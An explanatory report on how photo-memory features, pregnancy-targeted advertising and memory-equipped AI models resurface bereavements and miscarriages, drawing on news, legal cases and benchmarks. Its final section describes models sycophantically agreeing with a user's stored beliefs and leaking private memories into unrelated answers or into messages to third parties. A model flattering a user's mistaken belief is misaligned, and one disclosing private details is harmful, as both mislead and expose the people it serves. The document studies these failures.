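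By the end of 2015, Facebook had added a filter to Year in Review based on who was tagged in a photo. The Independent's *Facebook Year In Review will leave out sad pictures* quotes a spokesperson saying the new edition would leave out photos tagged with exes, blocked people or "memorialized" accounts, profiles Facebook has marked as belonging to someone who has died. Users could put these photos back.

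The filter works only if the dead person had a Facebook account, Facebook has memorialized it, and someone has tagged it in the photo. It would probably have missed Rebecca, the child whose picture had caused the outcry, because Facebook requires users to be at least 13. It would also have missed a stillborn baby, and Jeremy's father, who died before Facebook existed.

Memorialization often comes late as well. In *Making It Easier to Honor a Loved One on Facebook*, Sandberg (2019), then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that memorializing a profile can feel like a big step that not everyone is ready to take. She announced that only friends and family could now request it. Until they did, Facebook was using AI to keep dead people's profiles out of places where they might cause distress, such as birthday reminders and suggested guests for events.

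This addressed a gap, but Sandberg did not explain how the AI recognized a death. Condolences on a person's profile would be one plausible clue, so a death would be harder to detect if friends mourned elsewhere. Her announcement also covered profiles, and she did not mention old photographs in Memories. People Lustig and colleagues interviewed that year were still seeing dead relatives there.

The filter for former partners also has gaps. Facebook was excluding exes from memories in the feed by 2016, yet Cass saw the vacation picture with her ex-husband three years later. Paluri and Aziz do not explain how the software identified an ex. Relationship status would be an obvious source, but some couples never list one, and many old pictures have no tags.

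Apple has excluded some photos based on where they were taken. In April 2022, the technology site 9to5Mac found a list of "Sensitive Locations" in the code of a test version of the iPhone's software. The Photos app would never add pictures taken at these places to a memory. All 12 were connected to the Holocaust, including Auschwitz-Birkenau, the Anne Frank House and the US Holocaust Museum. Apple did not announce the list, according to *Between automated memory and history* (Vilvang, 2024), a study of the 61 reader comments under the 9to5Mac article.

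A place filter is simple and precise. It compares the coordinates stored with a photo against a list, so it misses photos without coordinates and places that are painful only to a particular user. One commenter wanted to add a hospital to the list so the app would stop making memories about an accident, and another could think of a few places of his own. Apple could not put such places on a list for everyone, because thousands of other families have pictures of newborns from the same hospital.

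Google has tried to recognize sensitive content in the pictures themselves. *A Snapshot of AI powered Reminiscing in Google Photos* acknowledges that Google's AI models can't always get this right. Software can confuse Western funerals with weddings, since both may show people in dark suits sitting in rows or around tables. Funerals in other cultures may not fit this pattern at all. Even a perfect funeral detector wouldn't remove other pictures of the person who died, such as those taken at the beach.

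Google therefore also relies on users to hide particular faces or dates. Its help page, *Find & manage your featured memories*, warns that hiding a face may not work perfectly in all photos.

### Albums made by AI

Newer features give the software more material to choose from and more control over how it is presented. Meta's *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) announced an option that searches a user's camera roll for "hidden gems" and turns them into collages and videos. The option was first available in the United States and Canada, and Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026) announced its expansion to the European Union and the United Kingdom in April 2026. The suggestions are private and appear in Stories, Feed and Memories. Users have to opt in and can turn the feature off at any time.

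Facebook's archive leaves out many painful pictures because people choose what they post. A camera roll also holds the pictures they didn't post, which can include an ultrasound scan that a couple never showed anyone or photos of a father's last days in a hospice. Neither announcement mentions a filter for deaths or separations. Opting in gives people some control, but someone may agree to cheerful collages months before losing a parent.

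*Google Photos' 2025 Recap turns to Gemini to find your highlights* describes a year-end recap in which Google's AI model, Gemini, picks out hobbies and other highlights for users in the United States. The recap also identifies the people who appear most in the year's photos. These could well include someone who died after a long illness, since families often take many pictures when they know time is short. Users can hide specific people from the recap, but they may not think to do so before seeing it.

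A model that can identify someone's hobbies from their photos could probably also detect a funeral or months of hospital visits. It might be a better filter than a list of places or memorialized accounts, but it might also wrongly classify a relative who had recovered as dead.

Apple's AI feature gives the user more say at the start. MacRumors' *Revisit Your Highlights of 2024 With Apple Intelligence's Memory Maker* (2024) describes a tool that turns a written request into a short film with music and a beginning, middle and end. Because the user asks for the film, it isn't resurfacing. A man who types his late wife's name has chosen the subject and the moment, and he expects to see her, though the software may still choose the wrong music.

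### Keeping the dead in view

Even a filter that correctly removed every picture of someone who had died could cause a different harm, by hiding pictures that many bereaved people are glad to see. According to Sandberg, more than 30 million people viewed memorialized profiles every month in 2019. They chose to visit those profiles, so the figure does not show that they wanted reminders in their feeds, but it is evidence against the idea that mourners generally want the dead kept out of sight.

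Leaving a death out can hurt as well. Another reader of Meyer's post had lost her mother in February 2014. Her Year in Review began in April or May, and she could not add the earlier months. She felt that Facebook was "somehow erasing my loss".

Apple's place filter drew a similar objection. The Jewish Chronicle's *Barring pictures from Holocaust-related sites from its Memories function* argues that people photograph such sites because they want to remember them. Some commenters in Vilvang's study also objected to Apple deciding what was sensitive in their photos. One suggested keeping the pictures and choosing more fitting music, or putting them in a separate, slightly hidden category. A few dozen comments on a technology site can't show what most iPhone users think, but part of the problem is how an app presents a photo, which a filter doesn't address. An app can change the music or remove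 confetti and still show the photo.

Facebook's Paluri told Inverse, in *One Year In, the "On This Day" Feature*, that one user might want only happy memories while another might want to remember the day they lost their cat. His solution was a model that learned from each person's likes, shares and dismissals. These are the same ambiguous signals described earlier, and what a grieving person wants to see may change from month to month.

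The objection is strong against deleting pictures or making them impossible to find, but weaker against keeping them out of the most prominent places. If a filter wrongly holds back a photograph, it is still in the library, but users can't unsee one that the app wrongly puts at the top of their feed. Facebook's automatic filters, as Paluri and Aziz described them, applied to memories in the feed, while a user's own list of excluded people and dates also covered the On This Day page and notifications. It seems, therefore, that users could still open the page and find what the automatic filters had kept out of the feed.

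That arrangement would have suited another of Meyer's readers, whose feed kept showing a photo of their late father kissing their late mother's hand after a waltz. Each attempt to dismiss it crashed the app, and the photo came back. The reader wanted to keep the photo but choose when to look at it. Jeremy, however, would not have seen the hunting photograph that day under the same arrangement.

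## Why baby advertisements continue after a pregnancy ends

Baby advertisements often continue after a pregnancy ends because companies rarely act on signs that it has ended, even though they can detect signs of a pregnancy within weeks. Few people who have lost a pregnancy want to keep seeing advertisements for prams, so hiding them carries much less risk than hiding photographs of someone who has died, which a bereaved person may value.

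### From a search to an audience

Melissa Elliott, a Londoner, started googling for advice when she found out she was pregnant. She says in HuffPost UK's *This Is What It's Like To Be Targeted By Baby Ads* that adverts for prams and baby products appeared in her social media feeds almost instantly. Gillian Brockell, then a video editor at the Washington Post, left many more traces of her pregnancy online. According to Euronews, she posted about it on Instagram with hashtags, clicked on Facebook advertisements for maternity clothes and created an Amazon gift registry, and friends tagged her in pictures of her baby shower.

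Platforms can use traces like these to place someone in an audience, a group that advertisers pay to reach. The advertiser chooses labels and doesn't need to know anyone's name. *Social Media Recruitment Strategies to Recruit Pregnant Women* describes how researchers in Calgary advertised a study of preterm birth in 2021 and 2022. On Facebook and Instagram, they chose women aged 18 to 50 who lived nearby and had interests such as "motherhood or baby shower". On Twitter, one of the labels was "life stages- moms". None of these labels shows whether a woman is pregnant now, so the advertisement included the question "Are you less than 32 weeks pregnant?" A woman who had recently miscarried could easily have been in the same audience. In nearly every campaign, she would also have seen a picture, such as one of a pregnant person and a baby in intensive care.

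Some companies also hold a due date, which lets them calculate the week of pregnancy on any other day. If *D* is the due date and *t* is today's date, both counted in days, then

week = 40 − (*D* − *t*) / 7.

Brockell's registry gave her due date as 24 January 2019. For 30 November 2018, 55 days earlier, the formula gives just over 32 weeks. For 24 April 2019 it gives almost 53 weeks, which a shop would take to mean a baby about three months old. The formula gives a result whether or not a baby has been born, so a company that relies on it will move from advertising maternity wear to advertising newborn goods on schedule. Anna, a London woman whose daughter Clara was stillborn, saw advertisements for post-maternity clothes and for weaning in the months that followed, according to GoodTo's *Woman taunted by Facebook adverts after the birth of her stillborn baby*. It isn't clear how those advertisers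 reached her, but the order of the advertisements is consistent with a schedule based on a due date.

The date can also reach companies the person has never dealt with. Kindelan (2018), in *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram*, quotes a woman who miscarried at 12 weeks and had never signed up with Shutterfly, a photo-printing company. Shutterfly packages encouraging her to capture memories of the first year began arriving on the baby's due date, about 28 weeks after the loss, and kept coming for months. Presumably another company had supplied the date.

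Pregnancy apps are one possible source of such data. Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?*, intercepted what 20 Android fertility and pregnancy apps sent to advertising services in October 2025. An experimenter followed a script in each app, entering events such as pregnancy, birth and loss where the app allowed it. Five apps sent enough data for an advertising network to infer what the user was doing. Two of them, BabyCenter and What to Expect, also sent details such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. BabyCenter's code turns the user's entries into an advertising label, such as "preg02,tri1" for an early pregnancy.

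The pregnancy sessions produced 2,663 requests to advertising services, at least 2.5 times as many as any other kind of journaling. But several apps showed advertisements without appearing to transfer any health data. The team may have missed some transfers, because it could recognize only readable text and had to leave out popular apps such as Flo and Clue.

### Gillian Brockell's letter

Brockell announced on 30 November 2018 that her son, Sohan, would be stillborn, according to Mamamia. She was already in the hospital delivering him. Popsugar's *Woman's Open Letter to Tech Companies After Stillbirth* calls it a 30-week stillbirth, while BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* says 32 weeks, which her due date supports. The 30-week figure may come from the hashtag #30weekspregnant, which she quoted in her letter.

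When she came home and picked up her phone, she saw the same maternity advertisements as before. She clicked "I don't want to see this ad" and said it was not relevant to her. She then began to see advertisements for nursing bras, strollers and DVDs about getting a baby to sleep through the night. "It seemed what it learned was that I had delivered," she told BuzzFeed News.

No company confirmed that explanation. Shops also sell strollers and nursing bras to women in late pregnancy, and Brockell's due date was still six weeks away when she published her letter on 11 December, so the change could have been due to the approaching date alone. Either way, the software gave her no way to report what had happened. HuffPost UK found in 2019 that Facebook offered only reasons such as "I find this offensive" and "I find this irrelevant".

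The last straw was an email from Experian, a credit-monitoring company, encouraging her to "finish registering your baby" for lifetime credit tracking, which she had never started. In an open letter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Experian, she listed the signs of her baby's death that they could have noticed. She had searched for "baby not moving", gone silent for three days, then posted an announcement that included the word "stillborn" and drew 200 teardrop emoticons from friends. If the companies could work out that she was pregnant, she argued, they could work out that her baby had died, and "advertise to me accordingly — or maybe, just maybe, not at all".

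Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice president of ads, apologized to a woman who had seen baby advertisements after a stillbirth. He pointed her to a setting that hides advertisements about parenting, which he admitted "still needs improvement". After using it, she saw an advertisement about adoption, which she had not searched for. Twitter said it was continuously improving its advertising products. In Fox News' *Woman who endured stillbirth pleads with tech companies to cease baby ads*, Experian said that it had apologized to her and that its email to her "was not based on marketing data", but did not say what the email was based on.

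Brockell thought she shouldn't have to change a setting to stop the advertisements. The companies had started showing them automatically, based on what she had shared, so she wanted the companies to stop them the same way. She suggested that a word like "stillborn" should trigger a break from the advertisements.

The BBC's *Bereaved mother criticises Facebook over baby ads* reports that an English mother of a stillborn girl, apparently the same Anna, still saw baby products after hiding parenting and three related topics. Facebook blamed a bug that it said it had fixed. The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* describes a similar complaint seven years later from Hayley Dawe, who had lost twins during pregnancy. She marked pregnancy advertisements on Facebook as spam but was still seeing them three weeks later, and she filmed four in just over 20 seconds of scrolling.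 Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager who left the company in 2021, told the BBC that the spam button "was not connected to anything", but he can't say what it did when Dawe used it.

In May 2026, the British MP Michelle Welsh wrote to Meta, asking it to meet bereaved families and make the advertisements easier to stop. Baby-loss charities and two medical royal colleges signed the letter. In its reply, quoted in Compton's *Meta baby ads are like 'a cot in your front room'*, Meta repeated the statement it had given the BBC the previous autumn.

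### Why a loss rarely stops them

Even software made for pregnancy often has nowhere to record a loss. Andalibi (2021), in *Symbolic Annihilation through Design*, analyzed the features of 166 pregnancy-related apps. According to her summary for the University of Michigan School of Information, *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail support individuals grieving pregnancy loss*, 72% did not account for loss at all, and 18% let users report one but offered no support. Andalibi also interviewed women in the United States who had recently lost a pregnancy. One had found no way to report her miscarriage in her app and stop its weekly comparisons of the baby to a piece of fruit. *Pregnancy Apps and the Silencing of Loss* reports that the popular app Pregnancy+ has only one place to register a loss, and that it is well hidden.

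There may be plenty of evidence of a loss outside these apps. Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy Loss and Unethical Algorithms*, argues that companies could easily recognize a loss from searches and support group membership, and that they have no excuse for failing to adapt. The paper is a short argument without original data, but some experiences support it. Kristin Vassallo, who lost her son at 20 weeks, told friends about his death in a Facebook post. She kept seeing baby advertisements, even though Facebook's On This Day feature showed her the post on every anniversary. Facebook had the information, even if its advertising software didn't use it.

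Other clues are harder to interpret. After Elliott's twin boys died at sixteen and a half weeks, she repeatedly googled "miscarriage", hoping Facebook would detect her loss. But women with healthy pregnancies also search for that word, often because they are frightened. Bereaved parents also keep visiting pregnancy websites and groups, because much of the information about loss is there. If software counts those visits as interest in pregnancy, looking for support could prolong the advertisements.

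A correction at one company doesn't reach the others. Hiding parenting advertisements on Facebook could not have stopped Experian's email or Shutterfly's packages. Rhiannon Lawson, whose son Hudson was stillborn at 22 weeks in March 2025, told the BBC that she was still getting pram advertisements, milestone notifications from pregnancy apps and discount offers from baby shops. People usually have to unsubscribe from such emails one by one, according to the Miscarriage Association's *Targeted advertising and how to stop it*.

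Advertisers have little financial reason to find out whether a pregnancy has ended. Suppose a shop pays £10 for every thousand views of an advertisement. If a bereaved woman sees it 50 times, the shop has wasted 50p, much less than it would cost to investigate what had happened to her. The platform gets paid for those views anyway. Advertisers do gain something by dropping people who never click. That may be why Elliott saw fewer baby advertisements after a few weeks, but they did not stop, and she had already been through the worst of them.

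### How common the distress is

The pregnancy charity Tommy's polled 1,116 women, 79% of whom had had a miscarriage and 21% a stillbirth. *Together for change* by Tommy's reports that 57% were upset at being targeted by online pregnancy adverts. Tommy's does not explain how it found the women, and people in touch with a baby-loss charity may differ from others. In the same poll, 84% felt there was an online community after baby loss, which helps explain why people stay on social media. Dawe said that coming off it "was not an option" because she had found other women there who were going through the same thing.

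*Sharing, Support-Seeking, and Managing Safety* looked at this problem through a survey and interviews with 92 people who had lost a pregnancy. Participants worked hard to find relevant content and safe places to talk, but struggled to manage what algorithms showed them.

None of this research counted the baby advertisements that people see after a loss, or tested whether they make grief worse. Jo and colleagues came closest to measuring this, but they recorded what apps sent out about an invented user, not which advertisements that user was then shown. The evidence of harm is therefore people's own testimony, which has been consistent since 2018 but can't show how many people are affected or for how long.

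### Tanya O'Carroll's case against Meta

Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner in London, went to court over Facebook's inference that she was pregnant, not over a loss. Within weeks of finding out she was pregnant in 2017, she saw her Facebook advertisements change to ones about babies and motherhood. "This was before I'd even told people in my private life," she says in the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*.

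She sued Meta in 2022 under Article 21 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people an absolute right to object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing. A company that receives such an objection has to stop, whatever its own interests. The two sides disagreed about whether targeted advertisements count as direct marketing, which UK law defines as advertising "directed to particular individuals". Meta said they don't, because advertisers on its platform can target only groups of at least 100 people.

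The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, intervened in support of O'Carroll on that question. The ICO's *O'Carroll v Meta*, a summary of its position, says that Meta was processing her data for direct marketing and that she had an absolute right to object. It adds that this was not a formal finding that Meta had broken the law. The ICO's argument seems stronger, because Facebook uses each woman's own data to decide whether she belongs in the group, even though a minimum group size limits what an advertiser can learn about one member.

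The parties reached an agreement on 21 March 2025, days before the hearing, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up 24 March 2025* (2025), so no court decided the point. Meta agreed not to show O'Carroll direct marketing advertisements on Facebook and not to process her data for that purpose, including by profiling her. Other users gained the regulator's support, but the agreement set no binding precedent.

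By that October, more than 10,000 people had sent Meta similar objections, O'Carroll told the BBC. As far as she and her lawyers knew, she was still the only one of Facebook's more than 50 million UK users who did not get personalized advertisements. Open Rights Group's *Tell Meta no to stalker ads* says that Meta took months to answer the objections the group had helped people send, and then did not confirm that it would stop.

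Meta instead announced "consent or pay" in September 2025. UK users could accept personalized advertisements or pay for an ad-free version, at £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 in the phone apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Launch Paid Version of Facebook and Instagram for UK* (2025). The ICO (2025) welcomed the change because Meta had previously made targeting part of its standard terms, which the regulator considered contrary to UK law. Open Rights Group argues in *Meta fails to respect data rights with consent or pay scheme* that people who refuse should get a free service with advertisements chosen by other means. Lawson thought it unreasonable to charge people "not to be shown upsetting content".

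Someone who has had a miscarriage can object or subscribe without telling Meta why. But a subscription costs money, an objection may not work, and neither affects emails, other apps or the post. She also has to know about both options and act on them after her loss, and Brockell called Facebook's settings "too confusing when you're grieving".

### Detection, expiry or no targeting

Brockell and Golpayegani both want companies to detect a loss and respond to it. To do that, a company has to infer something more private than the pregnancy, since many people who tell friends about a pregnancy never tell them about a miscarriage. The inference can also become another record of the loss, even when it is made to protect the person.

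Jo and colleagues found an example in the What to Expect app, which sends an advertising service a field describing the user's situation, such as trying to conceive, pregnant or caring for a baby. When the experimenter recorded a loss, the app left this field empty. The developers may have meant to keep the loss private, but the field was empty only in the pregnancy-loss session, so the blank revealed the loss. A second field still held the number 17, apparently the week in which the pregnancy had ended, so the advertising service also received the approximate date. The researchers think the leak was inadvertent.

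A record that a pregnancy ended at 17 weeks could be dangerous as well as painful, because it doesn't show whether the person had a miscarriage or an abortion. The US Supreme Court removed federal protection for abortion in 2022, and Jo and colleagues cite confirmation that US law enforcement agencies have used data from advertising markets for surveillance.

It could also attract a new set of advertisers. Golpayegani suggests that advertisements could recommend care for the mind or body after a loss, which would require labelling bereaved women as a group that companies could pay to reach. Kathryn Lee, who lost twins in 2024, saw advertisements for an IVF company, and Brockell saw one for adoption. There is no evidence that software chose either woman because of her loss, but both cases show that a product an advertiser considers relevant can be very unwelcome.

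The break that Brockell suggested would need much less information, provided that the software stopped baby advertisements and kept no record of the reason. It also wouldn't need to be very accurate. Suppose 6 out of 1,000 women in late pregnancy have a stillbirth, and a trigger detects 5 of them but also responds to 20 of the others. Only one in five of the women affected would be bereaved. That would be far too inaccurate for sending condolences, but the other 20 would only miss some pram advertisements. The software would still have to read people's posts or searches for signs of a death, which many people would object to.

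Automatic expiry avoids the problem by letting the inference of pregnancy lapse, but how soon depends on whether expiry is tied to the due date or to the last sign of pregnancy. Annie, another woman HuffPost UK interviewed, learned of a miscarriage at an eight-week scan. If an advertising audience expired on the due date, she would have stayed in it for another 32 weeks. If it expired 30 days after the last sign of pregnancy, she would have left it within about a month, as long as the software did not treat her attempts to hide advertisements as new interest. The 30-day rule would have stopped the targeting of Brockell around the end of December, before her due date but too late for the first weeks after her loss, which her letter describes.

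Expiry would inconvenience pregnant users very little, since their next search would put them back in the audience. Tina Nandha was pregnant again before her first baby's due date, and expiry would also suit people like her better than a lasting record of a loss. But it would have to apply to every copy of the data, including any that had reached a company like Shutterfly. None of the companies in these cases has published a test of expiry.

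If companies did not target people by pregnancy, they would not need to detect losses or remove anyone from an audience. Some people would miss the advertisements. Annie enjoyed them at first and clicked on every one she saw. Advertisers could still place baby products beside articles about babies, but Jo and colleagues found that this can leak information too, because the request for an advertisement often includes the page's address. One such address on BabyCenter contained the words "grief-loss".

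Of the three, not targeting pregnancy protects bereaved people best, because it works from the first day and they don't have to do anything. A short expiry is next best for companies that keep pregnancy audiences, perhaps with a break triggered by words like "stillborn" for users who agreed to it in advance. Neither would stop every baby advertisement, because some are aimed at broader groups. When Annie asked Facebook why she was still seeing one, it told her that the advertiser wanted to reach married women over 25.

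## How an assistant comes to mention a stored loss in an unrelated answer

Advertisers often overlook a loss, but an assistant can mistakenly bring one up when the user asks about something else. It stored the loss because she mentioned it once. Raising a stored memory that the user has not referred to is called proactive recall. It becomes over-personalization when the memory is irrelevant, repetitive, outdated or unwelcome.

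Researchers have measured this almost entirely with invented users and other AI models as judges. Their results show how often assistants mention things they should have left out, but not how much those mentions hurt people.

### Ten memories and a weekend away

Suppose an assistant has stored ten facts about a user:

1. User lives in Leeds.
2. User is vegetarian.
3. User's partner is named Tom.
4. User drives a small electric car.
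5. User enjoys easy coastal walks.
6. User miscarried during a weekend away in Whitby in March 2026.
7. User teaches chemistry.
8. User is learning Spanish.
9. User prefers short answers.
10. User's sister lives in York.

In September, she asks for ideas for a weekend away with Tom. Many products place every stored memory in the model's input, so the model receives all ten sentences along with her question. Several are useful. The car limits how far the couple can go, and the walks suggest the coast. The sentence about the miscarriage looks like the others, with nothing to mark it as private. It also fits the request unusually well, because it mentions a weekend away and gives her a reason to want a restful one. A model trained to give warm, personal answers could easily begin by saying how hard the spring must have been.

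Removing the memory from the input would prevent this, but the assistant might then recommend Whitby. The best answer probably leaves Whitby off the list without explaining why. This is silent use, in which a stored memory shapes an answer that never mentions it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from an answer whether a particular memory was in the model's input, and finds that memories can leak even when the answer doesn't repeat them. A person reading a list of seaside towns would be very unlikely to notice that a memory had shaped it.

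Some systems search the store first and pass on only the memories that resemble the question. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the question's embedding **q** with each memory's embedding **m**:

similarity = (**q** · **m**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**m**‖)

This is called cosine similarity. It is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and the software selects memories that score above a chosen threshold. The words "weekend away" appear in both the woman's question and the memory of her miscarriage. In an invented example, that memory might score 0.48, her love of coastal walks 0.35 and her diet 0.12. With a threshold of 0.40, the software would give the model only the memory of the miscarriage.

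*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such near matches, as well as questions unrelated to the user's past. The researchers wrote 1,700 test items based on long dialogues involving 20 people, and ran six models with no memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory always made over-personalization worse, lowering the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of completely unrelated answers. It scored 77.6 when its memory used plain similarity search and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that also summarizes what it has stored about the user. On "baiting" questions, which seem to concern the user's stored interests but don't, the score fell from 99.6 without memory to 59.0 with similarity search and 37.4 with MemU.

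Just over half of the items tested for repetition by checking whether a model gave nearly the same answer to different questions. Repetition was part of Brian Del Rosario's complaint when ChatGPT kept returning to his marriage. A user may easily forgive a single mention of a loss, but a user who sees it in every third answer can't use the assistant without thinking about the loss.

Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned memories even when no stored memory was relevant, so the model had to ignore them. The models also gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model places on each part of its input as it generates an answer. High attention doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer, but it is consistent with the low scores. The models tested are now old, so the causes are probably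 a better guide to current assistants than the scores.

### How often models bring up the wrong memory

PersistBench, the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, covers cases like the weekend in Whitby, in which a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences an answer about another. They call this cross-domain leakage. Each of the 200 leakage samples combines a question with 4 to 16 memories, ten on average, all of which the model receives. Another AI model grades the answer from 1 to 5 for misuse of memory, and a grade of 3 or more is a failure. A further 100 samples test the opposite problem, in which the model fails to use a memory that would help.

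The median leakage rate across 18 models was 53%, and the range was from 4% to 91%. These eight models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 5.0% |
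| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 91.0% | 12.0% |

These rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary conversation, partly because Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately chose hard samples. One model proposed a set of memories and a question, three others answered, and a judge scored how badly they failed. The software then produced variations on the memories and questions that caused the worst failures. The best of these were tested on three more models, and people checked every sample for realism.

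The scoring also raises the rates, because a sample fails if any one of three answers to it fails. If every answer had the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in three would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³.

A rate of 53% would then mean that *p* is about 22%. But if the same samples failed every time, 53% of single answers would fail. The median model's failure rate for a single answer to these hard questions is therefore between 22% and 53%.

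The models differed in how often they leaked memories into unrelated answers and how often they used helpful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked fairly rarely and almost always used a helpful memory, so good recall does not require constant reminders. GPT-4o also leaked rarely, but perhaps only because it rarely used its memories. Neither larger models nor those that reason before answering were consistently better. Six human annotators ranked eight of the models much as the AI judge had.

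When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between samples, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous level. Most leakage therefore depends on a link between the memory and the question. The link can be a matching phrase, such as "weekend away", and samples of this kind failed 52.5% of the time on average. It can also be a broad theme (47.4%), so a question about getting through a hard term at school might lead the model to mention the miscarriage as another hard time. In a third kind of failure, the model applies the user's history to somebody else (45.1%). The woman might ask what to buy for a pregnant colleague and receive advice shaped by her own loss.

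PersistBench also has 200 samples on sycophancy, where a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user instead of giving an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 97%. None of the main results concern grief in particular, but if the store contains "User believes she miscarried because she lifted boxes", the assistant could agree with that belief when she later asks about exercise in pregnancy.

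### Fewer mentions or better recall

One remedy is to give the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by raising the threshold for similarity search from 0 to 60%. Average leakage fell from 50% to 0, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. At that setting, an assistant would almost never mention a miscarriage at the wrong moment, but it would also rarely use a memory when it would help.

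Forgetting a loss can hurt too. Suppose the woman asks how to start running again, and the filter leaves out her miscarriage because she didn't mention it. She then has to explain it again, which she may have hoped to avoid by using an assistant with a memory.

Using a second AI model to choose the relevant memories gave a better balance. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%. Telling the model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced leakage but also suppressed useful ones. A prompt that software had refined using failed answers worked better. It told the model to separate directly relevant memories from those that were irrelevant or relevant only as context.

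Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory in the input but had another model sort them under topic headings such as "Health" and "Schedule" before the assistant received them. The researchers tested seven models on PersistBench. With eleven fixed headings, leakage fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points. When the sorting model could add its own headings, the average drop was 8.8 points, and leakage fell in all seven models.

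The flexible headings also made the models slightly better at using helpful memories, with failures falling from 23.3% to 20.7%. A similarity threshold of 0.50 reduced leakage much more, from 56.2% to 24.4%, but raised those failures to 71.3%. Grouping therefore helps with no obvious drawback, but most of the leakage remains. Even in DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models that improved most, leakage fell only from 69% to 55%.

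A miscarriage is also a difficult memory to group. Hannoon and colleagues found that grouping works best when the memory and the question each belong clearly to one topic. The Whitby memory could go under health, relationships or, if the sorting model created the heading, travel. Under "Travel", it would be grouped with the memories the assistant needs to plan a weekend away. A real store may also hold hundreds of memories, compared with at most 16 in these samples.

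### When the answer goes to someone else

Mentioning a loss can do a different kind of harm when the assistant is writing to another person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how models use stored details in such messages. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 details on subjects such as health, money and relationships, and had models write for them to recipients such as landlords, employers and loan officers. A detail could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another, as contextual integrity would suggest.

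People disagree about what is private, so the researchers had GPT-5 judge each detail from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. They scored only the details on which all three viewpoints agreed. The results therefore cover clear cases and leave out many of the delicate ones.

Mireshghallah and colleagues had models attempt each message five times and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. By this measure, GPT-4o revealed 14.8% of the details, GPT-5 25.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, but it also included only 43.9% of the details its messages needed. Asking the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

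With one attempt per message, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. If each message independently had a 2% chance of mentioning a miscarriage, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of 40 messages mentioned it. So someone who uses an assistant for all their correspondence needs it to be much more reliable than someone who uses it once a month.

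*Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the same test, reports that further training to make a model more helpful can lead it to volunteer private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Inheritance disputes usually follow a death, so this detail could reveal a bereavement even if the message never mentions the person who died.

A newer test suggests the problem continues in more recent models. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.6-luna with five memory systems and 729 messages to write. The model revealed at least one inappropriate detail in between 57.6% and 71.7% of the messages, depending on the system. The researchers had turned off the model's reasoning, which may have affected the results.

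They then added a separate model to the system with the fewest leaks. The model checked each memory and withheld sensitive information unless the task clearly needed it. The share of messages with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share that a judge rated as helpful fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. This was a much better tradeoff than the strict similarity thresholds achieved.

### Tests with a miscarriage or a bereavement

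Most of these tests treat a loss as one private detail among many, but in *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks specifically about sensitive events. They used GPT-5.5 to turn pooled, anonymized records of activity on Meta's platforms into 200 detailed simulated users with posts, messages, calendars and conversations with assistants. They then gave users invented events from a list of 15 topics, including miscarriage, bereavement, divorce and fertility problems.

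In one task, the user asks an ordinary question, and the assistant has to answer without mentioning the event. In another, the user asks nothing, and the assistant has to decide whether to send a message. Because its records contain a recent sensitive event, the right decision is to stay silent. The models received the user's history in different ways. Some saw all of it, some saw a short profile that the model had written, some received retrieved facts, and some searched through files. The scores are percentages, and higher is better:

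| Model and form of memory | Answers without mentioning the event | Sends no message about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 64.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.5, written profile | 63.1 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.5, retrieved facts | 58.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.5, file search | 70.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 38.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written profile | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, file search | 73.1 | 60.9 |
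| Claude Sonnet 4.6, file search | 77.3 | 47.7 |

Even the best combination was far from reliable, and doing well at one task didn't necessarily mean doing well at the other. GPT-5.5 with file search was the best of the four GPT-5.5 versions at leaving the event out of an answer, but the worst of all eight at staying silent. A developer who has tested only an assistant's answers can't assume its messages will be as discreet.

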